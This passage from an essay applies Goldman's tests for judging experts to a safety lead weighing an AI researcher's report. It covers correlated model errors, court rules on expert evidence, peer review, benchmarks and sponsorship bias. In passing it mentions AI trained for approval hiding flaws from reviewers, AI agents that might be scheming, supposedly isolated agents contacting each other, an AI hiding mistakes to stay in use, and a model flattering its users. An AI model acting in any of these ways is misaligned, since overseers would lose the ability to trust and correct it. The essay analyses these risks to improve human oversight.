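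Training for approval may also make the reports sounder, and to that extent the example is too pessimistic. But with nine in ten flaws hidden, about 81 of the 100 reports would have to be sound, up from 60, for a pass to be as strong evidence of soundness as it was at the start.

Neither figure comes near the 0.98 she needs. For a pass alone to raise her confidence from 0.6 to 0.98, reviewers would have to pass fewer than 3% of flawed reports while still passing 95% of sound ones. Better ordinary reviewing can't achieve this, because even if reviewers caught every visible flaw, the original 4 hidden ones would keep her confidence at about 0.95.

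The safety lead should find out whose approval was used to train the AI researcher. If the same people review its report, or the reviewers share their habits, the training has selected for errors that the reviewers tend to miss. Reviewers with a different background who played no part in the training might catch some of these errors, though they will share some blind spots with any other human reader. A good reviewer gets credit for finding a flaw and none for passing a report. If a reviewer finds a flaw, the safety lead can have her colleagues confirm it before she says to wait.

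## Counting agreement among advisers

If one AI researcher can't settle the question, the safety lead could ask several. Goldman lists agreement from additional putative experts as his second source of evidence. With AI, the lab can start ten copies of the researcher almost as easily as one. How much their agreement should raise her confidence in their answer depends on how they came to agree.

Suppose the laboratory has tested the AI researcher on training methods that the laboratory already knew to be sound or flawed, and the AI endorsed 95% of the sound ones and 40% of the flawed ones. (These figures are invented, like the rest of the case.) An endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.40, or 2.375. Her probability of 0.6 that the claim is true is equivalent to odds of 1.5 (the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false). Multiplying these odds by 2.375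 gives 3.56, or a probability of 0.78. She needs odds above 50 to say "go".

### What a second endorsement adds

Goldman works out the value of a second endorsement with elementary probability:

1. The likelihood ratio for two endorsements is the probability that both advisers endorse the claim if it is true, divided by the probability that both endorse it if it is false.
2. The probability that both endorse it is the probability that the first does, times the probability that the second does given that the first has.
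3. So the ratio for both is the first adviser's ratio multiplied by a second fraction: P(second endorses | first endorses, claim true) / P(second endorses | first endorses, claim false).
4. If the second adviser is equally likely to agree with the first whether the claim is true or false, this fraction is 1, and the second endorsement adds nothing.

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They would endorse any claim of his, true or false, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence beyond his own endorsement. Yet each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, because they hold the same opinions. Goldman uses the example to criticise a model by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner (1981), which gives some weight to anyone who does better than a random device. On that model, every extra follower would push the novice further towards the guru's opinion.

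A second adviser who goes along with the guru only 80% of the time, or 40%, also adds nothing if the rate is the same for the guru's true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

At the other extreme, two advisers are conditionally independent if, once the truth is known, knowing one's opinion doesn't help predict the other's. Ten conditionally independent endorsements would each multiply the safety lead's odds by 2.375, for a combined factor of about 5,700, and raise her probability to 0.9999. Five would be enough for her to say "go". But if ten copies of the AI researcher always err together, her probability is still 0.78 after she hears all of them.

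Counting advisers can also mislead her when they disagree. Suppose the ten copies say "sound" and one independent adviser with the same record says "flawed". That adviser rejects 5% of sound methods and 60% of flawed ones, so its objection divides her odds that the method is sound by 12, and the probability falls to 0.23. Goldman similarly argues that creationists would not deserve more belief than evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists.

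### Whether to presume independence

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may count experts after all. By Pollock's principle, we may treat a factor we know nothing about as irrelevant until we learn otherwise. So a novice with no evidence of a connection between two experts could presume that their opinions are independent, except that both are influenced by the truth. Goldman replies that this is a poor default because experts in the same field very often learn from the same third person or group, even when neither influences the other, and novices can know this.

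Goldman allows that scientists' agreement can count as evidence. A novice may reasonably expect scientists to criticise one another, which makes them partly independent. The novice could not expect this if scientists' beliefs came entirely from negotiation among themselves, as some sociologists of science seem to hold.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, disputes the claim that advisers who depend on each other add nothing. He argues that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption, and that neither of Goldman's examples, a guru with followers and a rumour that several people repeat, is convincing. Followers can at least supply evidence through their choice of guru. Suppose half of all gurus judge claims correctly 90% of the time and the other half only 50%, and a novice can't tell them apart. A guru's endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 2.3. Now suppose a careful follower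 joins 80% of the good gurus she meets and 20% of the poor ones. Learning that this follower has joined the guru raises the ratio to 4.6, even if she repeats his every word. More such followers would push it towards 9, the ratio for a guru known to be good, but not past it.

This example fits Goldman's formula, because the follower is more likely to be following the guru when the guru is right. But it shows that copying alone doesn't make someone a non-discriminating reflector. Copies of an AI researcher did not choose to follow it after looking at its record, so their agreement doesn't provide this kind of information.

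Coady offers a qualified defence of going by the numbers, but he thinks Goldman's principle hints at something true, which he explains using economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people decide one after another and can see earlier choices. Once a few have chosen the same way, it can be sensible for the next person to follow them whatever her own evidence suggests, and from then on observers learn nothing new from each further choice. The same can happen when reviewers sign a report in turn. The laboratory can avoid it by collecting every verdict before any reviewer sees another's.

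### How often language models make the same mistakes

Asking the same model again gives the weakest kind of second opinion. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compared each error by two models with three more answers from the model that made it. All three answers repeated the mistake in four of nine errors by DeepSeek's model and two of eight by Anthropic's Sonnet. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that prompting a model to try a different strategy on each attempt did not help in competition mathematics.

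Different models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set, with 349 models and questions that mostly had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

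Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how much models agree beyond what their accuracy would predict. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. They also had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher grades to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. If a second AI system reviews an AI researcher's report, it may therefore approve the report partly because it would have made the same mistakes.

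More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared their verdicts with trusted answers. They measured the correlation between the models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always err together. To convert a correlation ρ among n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones, they used a standard formula:

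effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Five small models, each prompted in two ways, made ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21, equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three rival developers and were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

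Human experts share errors too, but probably fewer than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This matters to the safety lead because the claim that the next model will have no serious fault is also a forecast.

Advisers can make the same mistakes because they share evidence as well as training. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three models that were each right about 82% of the time when deciding how real events had turned out. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote should have been right 91% of the time, but it was right only 83% of the time. The models often failed together because the evidence they had retrieved was ambiguous,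 incomplete or misleading, and better advisers can't fix that if they all read the same evidence.

### Mistakes that every adviser makes

Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. It is based on the average correlation between pairs of judges, but the safety lead needs to know how often all of them endorse a flawed method at once. She therefore cannot rely on the 0.97 she would get after ten endorsements by raising 2.375 to the power of 3.5, the effective number.

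How often each pair of advisers is wrong together doesn't determine how often all of them are. Suppose three advisers are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. All three might be wrong together a quarter of the time, with exactly one wrong the rest of the time. Or exactly two might be wrong three-quarters of the time and none the rest of the time, so all three are never wrong together. In both cases, each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time.

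Language models seem to all fail together more often than the correlations between pairs of them predict. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, while a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Models that are all wrong about a mathematics problem may still give different answers, but on a yes-or-no question like the safety lead's, they would all give the same wrong answer.

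However many advisers she asks, they must unanimously endorse fewer than 3% of flawed methods, the same limit as for the flawed reports that reviewers could pass. *LLMs as a Jury* reported good results from cross-model agreement in mathematics, but a panel was unanimous and wrong on 6 of 198 science questions. Four of these were genuine shared errors, in which the models had adopted the same convention or assumption. Those four are 2% of all the questions, but it is fairer to compare her limit with their share of the questions that a given model got wrong, which would be higher.

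### Evidence that depends on shared assumptions

Pieces of evidence in a single report can depend on each other, as advisers do. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI agent that writes ten papers, each giving evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If the papers were independent, the risk would look low. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how such agents behave, they could all fail together if that theory is wrong. Even if each paper were correct within its stated uncertainty, the overall safety assessment would still be far too confident.

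They list three sources of such dependence. AI agents share weights (the numbers that training adjusts), training data and training processes. Human reviewers share biases. Research shares assumptions and methods, whoever does it. Some of these connections are easy to spot, such as two papers using the same technique, but others are unknown. A group of papers may depend on each other even if no two of them appear to. The connections are harder to find when agents produce a very large amount of research.

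An agent could select a few key papers to make the job easier, but people would then be relying on its judgement about which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues think methods from forecasting and safety engineering may help, including diagrams that map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. They acknowledge that human research has the same weakness, but expect it to be worse when one system does most of the work.

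Copies of an AI that are meant to be separate may still communicate with each other. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that METR and the research group Redwood Research found contact between agents that were supposed to be isolated.

### Choosing a second adviser

Goldman describes two ways a second adviser can become more likely to agree with a true claim than with a false one. She may reach her opinion without relying on the first adviser, for example by running her own experiment. Or she may listen to the first adviser's reasons, look for objections he never considered, and agree only after answering them. In the laboratory, the second adviser should therefore design its own tests for faults, because rerunning the AI researcher's tests would only confirm that the researcher had reported them correctly.

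The laboratory can also measure how much a second adviser adds. Suppose the AI researcher endorsed 80 of 200 methods that the laboratory knows are flawed. The laboratory then counts how many of those 80 the second adviser also endorses. The table assumes that each of the last three advisers endorses 95% of the sound methods that the AI researcher endorsed.

| Second adviser | Flawed methods it endorses, out of 200 | Of those, how many also fooled the AI researcher | Safety lead's probability if both endorse |
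|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy | 80 | 80 | 0.78 |
| More accurate, similar mistakes | 40 | 40 | 0.87 |
| Equally accurate, independent | 80 | 32 | 0.89 |
| Equally accurate, different mistakes | 80 | 8 | 0.97 |

The adviser in the second row makes half as many mistakes as those below it but is less useful as a second opinion. Her confidence would exceed 0.98 only if a second adviser endorsed at most 5 of the 80 methods that the AI researcher wrongly endorsed.

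Weaker models may be worth including because they differ from stronger ones. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of all eleven was right slightly less often than a vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone, so greater diversity doesn't always make up for lower accuracy.

The laboratory might also shortlist advisers by how differently they write. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended questions. They measured how many patterns each pair of models shared by testing how well a program could compress the two models' answers together. Pairs that shared fewer patterns also shared fewer wrong answers on all ten separate benchmarks. The link was modest, and Tieman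 and Markou did not test whether choosing advisers this way improves a group's decisions.

These measurements do not measure how often the advisers would miss the same fault in a model nobody has built. A set of known flaws contains only the kinds that somebody has already found, so it leaves out any fault that every current system overlooks. The safety lead should therefore treat the 0.97 in the last row as too high.

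An objection would be easier to act on. If the adviser in the last row rejected the method that the AI researcher had endorsed, her probability would drop from 0.78 to 0.17, and she could say "wait". A copy that makes exactly the same mistakes could never give her that warning.

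## Using credentials and official vetting

Most people rely on others to assess experts, as a patient relies on the medical school that taught her surgeon and the board that licensed him. The safety lead could do the same with the AI researcher. Goldman puts such appraisals, including formal credentials, third on his list of evidence. He treats them as a kind of agreement among experts, because authorities certify trainees who have mastered the methods and accepted the basic facts that the certifiers consider fundamental. A credential is therefore weak evidence of expertise if the certifiers are wrong about those fundamentals.

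Among people who already have credentials, higher status may not mean better answers. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman and colleagues (2011) asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would answer sets of questions, then compared the predictions with the results. The experts were consistent about who ranked highest, but their rankings were a poor guide to who answered best. The study mostly compared people who had qualifications, so it doesn't show that qualifications are useless, but it does suggest that a novice gains little by preferring the more eminent of two qualified advisers.

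### How courts vet experts

American judges have to decide which experts a jury may hear, and they have long been unhappy about the supply of experts. In *Trials & tribulations*, Haack, a philosopher who writes on scientific evidence, quotes the Supreme Court's 1858 complaint that opposing expert opinions "may be obtained in any amount".

The first influential test for admitting scientific evidence came from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a defendant wanted to use the result of an early lie detector. The court refused, holding that a scientific principle must have gained general acceptance in its field. This test let judges rely on what scientists thought of a technique without understanding the science themselves. But someone had to tell judges what scientists thought, and according to the National Academies, courts sometimes took the word of a "self-validating expert", who testified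 that the field accepted the technique she was using.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families claimed that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused their children's birth defects. The Supreme Court told federal judges to look at the expert's methods and suggested four things to consider, none of them necessary or sufficient:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and has done so;
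- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

When the case returned to the appeals court in 1995, Judge Kozinski ruled against the families again, noting that none of their experts had published work on Bendectin in a scientific journal. *Peer Review and Publication* (Haack, 2007) quotes his view that publication is a significant sign that research meets at least the "minimal criteria of good science", though it doesn't guarantee that the testimony is right.

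Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the test. Since December 2023 it has required the party that offers an expert to show the judge that four things are more likely than not:

1. The expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury.
2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
4. The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

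Daniel Capra, who worked on the amendment as reporter to the committee that drafts the rules, explains why it was adopted in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024). Many courts had let juries decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied the method properly, although the rule left these questions to the judge. Forensic experts also routinely claimed more certainty than their methods could support. Capra found such overstatement in about a quarter of the reported federal criminal cases in his digest. The committee rejected an outright ban on overstatement, partly because members feared endless arguments about words like "definitely". Instead it reworded the rule's fourth requirement to direct judges to consider whether the expert's opinion goes further than the method allows. In its official note, the committee warns forensic experts against claiming complete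 certainty when their method is subjective, and tells judges to get an estimate of the method's error rate where possible.

The safety lead can use the fourth requirement without following the AI researcher's argument. "No serious fault" is an unqualified claim based on a method that involves a good deal of judgement. She can ask how often that method misses a serious fault, and if she gets no answer, she can treat that as a reason to say "wait". But a judge only decides whether the jury may hear the expert, and the jury decides how much to believe. The safety lead has to do both, and a method that is more likely than not to be reliable won't get her to 0.98.

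### Brewer's objection

In *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998), Brewer doubts that judges can apply such tests. He imagines mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem and settle the matter by having twelve non-mathematicians listen to both sides and decide. He thinks the law does something disturbingly close to this.

Brewer argues that someone who chooses between rival scientists needs to understand, in a special sense he defines, what science aims at and how it works. Judges and juries usually don't, so they go by credentials, reputation and demeanour. He calls this way of choosing "epistemically arbitrary" and argues that the decisions that depend on it often lack justification from the law's own point of view. They violate a principle he calls intellectual due process, which requires that the reasoning behind a legal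 decision not be arbitrary. Two years later Beecher-Monas argued that many judges ignore the science when they apply *Daubert* and use convenient rules with little scientific basis, so they exclude uncontroversial evidence and admit evidence that has no scientific foundation.

Brewer seems to go too far in his objection to credentials. If holders of a certificate have been right more often than other people, the certificate is a reason to believe its holder, even for someone who knows nothing about the subject. This is the same reasoning as Goldman's R*. Brewer's objection is much stronger when both experts hold the same certificate, as they often do in court, or when nobody has checked whether certified people do better. It also applies to error rates, the *Daubert* factor that looks easiest to use. A judge can ask for an error rate, but she needs some scientific knowledge to tell whether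 the study behind it resembles the case in front of her.

Still, the procedure does not depend entirely on how well the judge understands science. She can refuse to admit the testimony, and the other side has a strong incentive to hire someone to look for mistakes in it. The expert also knows that lying under oath is a crime and that other lawyers will read the transcript.

### When the witness is a machine

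Much of this protection disappears if a party presents a computer's conclusion without an expert. The law professor Bellin points out that no American evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026).

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap. It would apply the four requirements of Rule 702 to AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. In the revised draft, a party would ordinarily have to bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The draft's explanatory note lists questions for the judge, and several of them would serve the safety lead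 just as well:

- Has anyone validated the system in circumstances close enough to this case?
- What records does it keep, and can others reproduce or audit its output?
- Have evaluators independent of the developer examined it, and do they and the opposing party have access to it?
- Does the opposing party know enough about how and why it works?

According to the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that its method has not been shown to be reliable, though validation studies can overcome this. For the AI researcher, the first question is the difficult one because the closest available cases are earlier models.

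The committee also worries that nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This is true of its example, a program that compares two works of art. A language model can answer questions, but it produces fluent replies easily and doesn't risk a perjury charge if they are false.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 may never take effect. In May 2026 the committee put off asking for further public comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years away. At expert panels in October, speakers had trouble separating "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) described officials as moving towards shelving the project. Ontario has got further with a different approach.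 Its proposed rules would make parties disclose which AI system they used, their prompts and how developers trained the system, and would leave the judge to assess reliability, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).

### What peer reviewers catch

*Daubert* gives weight to peer review, and so do most scientists. An editor sends a manuscript to a few researchers in the same field, who read it, usually without pay, and recommend accepting it, rejecting it or asking for changes. These reviewers rarely repeat the experiments.

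For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On average, the reviewers found 2.6 of the nine errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper made little difference.

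A reviewer who finds on average 2.6 of nine errors has about a 29% chance of finding any given one. Three such reviewers, working independently, would all miss it about 36% of the time. The safety lead must let through fewer than 3% of flawed reports, which would take eleven such reviewers if each flawed report contained one major error. In practice even eleven would be too few, because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

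Reviewers also disagree about what deserves publication. In 2021 NeurIPS, a large conference on AI research, gave 882 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Many of these disagreements were probably about how interesting a paper was rather than whether it was correct, so they are weaker evidence of missed errors than the *BMJ* experiment.

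Peer review works as well as it does because reviewers know the subject and editors can reject papers. Authors also expect to submit more papers, under the same name, to people who remember their earlier ones. Much of the checking happens after publication, when other scientists try to build on a result and find that they can't. The safety lead decides before this later checking can happen.

### What a licence adds

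A doctor's licence depends on several safeguards. She passes examinations set by people who know the answers, then practises under supervision. Once she is licensed, patients can sue her for negligence, and a medical board can revoke her licence.

Doctors' licensing examination scores predict their patients' outcomes to some degree. In *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care by international medical school graduates*, Norcini and colleagues (2014) compared foreign-trained doctors' scores on part of the US licensing examination with deaths among their hospital patients in Pennsylvania. Patients whose doctor had scored one standard deviation (about 20 points) higher had a 4% lower risk of dying. The effect is modest, but these doctors had all passed, and the difference between those who pass and those who fail may be larger. Medical examiners can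 also learn from many past cases what the right answer was.

Unlike the examination, liability and the threat of losing her licence give a doctor a reason to be careful when nobody is watching. If she is careless anyway, the board can at least stop her from treating more patients.

The AI researcher's developer can withdraw it after a serious mistake, which protects later users. The threat of withdrawal won't make the system more careful if it has no aims. If it wants to remain in use, the threat gives it a motive to avoid mistakes but also to hide any it makes. Doctors have both motives too. The developer, not the system, would pay any damages, and may then examine its systems more thoroughly.

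Reputation is just as hard to transfer to AI models. A doctor is the same person at the examination, in the operating theatre and before the medical board, but an AI model's name may cover thousands of copies running at once, and after an update it may refer to a system that behaves differently. A reputation attached to the name can still be useful, but the system that gave the bad advice may be out of service by the time the reputation suffers.

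### Anderson's criteria

Courts, journals and medical boards have staff and legal powers that ordinary people lack. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposes criteria for assessing scientific testimony that an ordinary person could apply with a web browser, using climate science as her example. Journalists need something similar because they often cannot directly judge whether what their sources tell them is valid, as Time (2025) remarks in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*. His guide for them includes a section on Anderson's criteria.

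Anderson's first criterion is expertise. She ranks laypeople lowest, followed by scientists from other fields, people with a doctorate in the relevant field, and finally those who do research in it and whose work their colleagues recognise. The second criterion is honesty. Conflicts of interest, past fraud, and selective or misleading quotation count against a speaker. The third is epistemic responsibility, which means answering to other people who know the subject. Someone lacks it if he avoids peer review, or keeps repeating a claim that others have refuted without replying to them. Anderson then tells the layperson to find out whether the people who meet these criteria agree.

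Ranking experts by academic credentials is nearly useless for an AI researcher, which has no doctorate. But most of the evidence used to judge a person's honesty is available for an AI in some form. For example, its developer or outside testers may have caught it inventing results and published what they found. Avoiding peer review also counts against a person's honesty, but for an AI this criterion really applies to the laboratory, which decides who sees the system's work.

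A scientist who repeats a refuted claim has heard the refutation and is ignoring it, but a new copy of an AI system may never have seen it. So the safety lead can't conclude from one repeated claim that the system is irresponsible, or from one graceful correction that it is responsible, because the next copy may make the same mistake. Her colleagues could keep a file of the objections that earlier copies conceded, give it to each new copy, and see whether the copy takes them into account.

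### Benchmark scores as credentials

An AI system's closest equivalent to a diploma is its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a way to mark the answers. Developers publish these scores when they release a model. Like a good exam, a benchmark lets anyone compare two systems that answered the same questions, and a program often marks the answers, which keeps charm and a confident manner from affecting the score.

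The answers may be wrong, however. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam mentioned earlier, and estimated that 6.5% contained an error. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. A system that gets close to full marks on such a test must be repeating some of its mistakes.

AI models may also have seen a benchmark's questions during training, because developers train them on text from the internet, where benchmark questions and answers often end up. Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by writing new problems in the style of a popular benchmark. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, although the leading models of the time did only slightly worse.

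A pass on a qualifying test is weaker evidence of ability if some systems saw the answers during training. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of all candidate systems are good at finding faults in training methods, and that good systems pass the test 90% of the time and poor ones 20%. A system that passes is then 82% likely to be good. If half of the poor systems saw the answers during training and always pass, poor systems pass 60% of the time overall, and a system that passes is only 60% likely to be good. An outsider who knows only the scores can't tell which case applies.

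Writing new questions and keeping them secret would fix most of this, but the questions would still cover only the kinds of fault that someone has already found. A bar examination has a similar limit, though most lawyers spend their careers on problems like those their examiners have met.

### Certified versions and self-certification

A credential applies only to the thing that was tested. In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and cited a second-place ranking on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The version that earned this ranking was experimental, tuned for conversation, and different from the model Meta released to the public. When LMArena tested the public version, it ranked 32nd.

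In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later said that its automated tests had looked good and that trial users had liked the new version. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they had no power to stop the release, and OpenAI went ahead.

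Official vetting can miss changes to a product when the developer does much of its own certifying. The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the safety work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. An early safety analysis described flight-control software that could move the aircraft's horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and officials who had relied on the earlier figure didn't fully appreciate the change. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after the software repeatedly pushed their noses down, killing 346 people.

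It made some sense to delegate to Boeing's engineers, because they knew the aircraft better than the regulator did. AI developers are in the same position, and they too have an interest in a favourable result, which the next step covers. They resemble the self-validating expert of *Frye*, except that they don't have to satisfy a judge. In the invented laboratory, the AI researcher's developers are the people best able to assess it.

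The laboratory can at least make sure that its test results apply to the system it is using. It should record exactly which weights, instructions and tools the tested version had, and repeat the tests whenever any of these change. This is stricter than the rule for surgeons, who learn new techniques without retaking their exams, because retraining can change an AI system much faster than experience changes a surgeon.

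Outside bodies can certify that an organisation manages its AI systems according to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for these certifiers, and national accreditation bodies can check their competence. An older standard, ISO/IEC 17025, sets similar requirements for testing laboratories. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a company has procedures for handling risk and follows them, but not that a particular system's conclusions are right. The European Union's AI Act goes further and provides for independent assessment of some high-risk systems, but it lets developers assess most of them themselves and exempts systems built solely for scientific research. An AI researcher used only inside a laboratory might well fall under that exemption.

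None of these schemes provides an examiner who can judge whether a piece of alignment research is sound. METR comes closer, as an outside body whose staff understand how AI systems behave, but it had no authority to hold back a model. The safety lead has that authority over one model but lacks an examiner's knowledge. She could share it with the colleague who best understands the work, so that either of them could hold the model back.

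## Finding out what the adviser stands to gain

The colleague who best understands an AI researcher's work may also expect a bonus when the new model comes out. Interests and biases are the fourth source of evidence on Goldman's list, and he considers them among the easier things for a novice to discover. When two experts contradict each other and only one has a reason to mislead, Goldman thinks a novice with no other evidence is justified in believing the other one.

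### How an interest misleads a sincere adviser

An adviser who stands to gain from a particular answer can give biased advice while believing it. Goldman's example is an expert who regularly testifies for the defence in one kind of lawsuit. Her reputation as a defence witness depends on how she performs in the current case, so she gains by testifying strongly, and she may still believe everything she says. Researchers make many small choices, such as which comparison to make, when to stop looking for problems and which doubts to mention. A researcher who hopes for a particular answer can lean towards it in each of these choices without noticing.

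Goldman's evidence comes from Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who compared published economic analyses of whether new cancer drugs were worth their price, not trials of whether they worked. Nine of the 24 studies with non-profit sponsors (38%) reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with one of the 20 sponsored by drug companies (5%). Friedberg and colleagues identified no bias in any individual study. The pattern appeared only when they compared the studies, which is discouraging for a safety lead who has only one report.

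With so few studies, the size of the gap is very uncertain. *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis*, a commentary, gives figures from a much larger study of 8,192 such analyses. Of the industry-sponsored analyses, 78.7% put the cost of an extra year of healthy life below $50,000, compared with 65.4% of the others.

### What sponsorship does to drug trials

Trials of whether drugs work show a similar pattern. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review of 75 papers by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, found that industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the sponsor's product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The usual checks for bias did not explain this, since industry studies did about as well as others on most of them and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which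 treatment. But the conclusions of industry studies agreed less often with their own results.

The most recent systematic review, *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023), covered 2,725 trials. Commercial funding alone made no clear difference to the size of the effect a trial reported. But where the funder was likely to have influenced how researchers designed, ran or reported the trial, the trials exaggerated the treatment's effect by 12% on average (95% confidence interval 3% to 21%). These results are milder than earlier findings, so Nejstgaard and colleagues want other researchers to confirm them.

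One difficulty with such comparisons is that companies may sponsor trials of better drugs, or pick weak drugs to compare them with. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other but had different funders. For example, the antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Overall, a drug looked 49% more effective when its own manufacturer was involved.

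Most of this effect arose because trials in which the manufacturer's drug did well were more likely to be published. The effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, though other practices changed in the same period.

In *¿Hay un sesgo de financiación en la investigación biomédica?*, Roig-Loscertales (2025) argues that sponsorship is not a bias under Cochrane's definition, which requires an identified mechanism and evidence that it systematically distorts results. He says funding meets neither condition, and adds that industry trials follow the rules on registration and reporting at least as well as publicly funded ones. Oostrom's work partly answers him, because selective publication is a mechanism and she measured its effect. He could still reply that selective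 publication is a known bias with its own name, and that public researchers can do it too.

A novice doesn't need to settle whether funding is a separate bias, because knowing who paid still helps her predict the result. His objection is stronger against fixed discounts. Roig-Loscertales describes the philosopher Miriam Solomon's proposal to correct industry results by the average exaggeration. In her example, a drug that makes pain relief 3 times as likely as a placebo does would drop to 1.46 times. Nejstgaard and colleagues found an exaggeration of 12%, and only in trials where the funder probably had influence. Correcting for that would lower the drug's figure only to about 2.6. Finding out what the funder was able to influence is more useful than applying a fixed discount.

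The safety lead can copy the remedy that seems to have worked for drug trials and have the AI researcher file a list of its planned tests before it runs any. Her laboratory can also record every experiment in a log that the AI cannot edit. Colleagues can then look for tests that are missing from the report. This is easier than with human scientists, who may forget an experiment that came to nothing or never write it down. These checks won't catch a bad choice of tests in the plan.

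### Keeping interested people out

The simplest remedy is to exclude anyone who stands to gain. In the United States, committees of outside experts advise the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve drugs. The law generally bars these experts from matters that affect their own finances, though the agency can grant waivers. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 committee meetings. At 73% of them, at least one voter disclosed a conflict of interest, but only 1% of members stepped aside. Excluding voters with conflicts would have made the result less favourable to the drug in most cases, but would not have reversed any majority.

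Excluding advisers who stand to gain also shuts out expertise, because the people who know a drug best have often worked with its maker. The problem is worse with AI advisers, because the most capable systems come from companies that sell AI. A laboratory that excluded every adviser with something to gain would be left with weaker systems.

### Telling the listener about the interest

Most institutions settle for disclosure: the adviser reveals the interest and the listener decides what to make of it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure.

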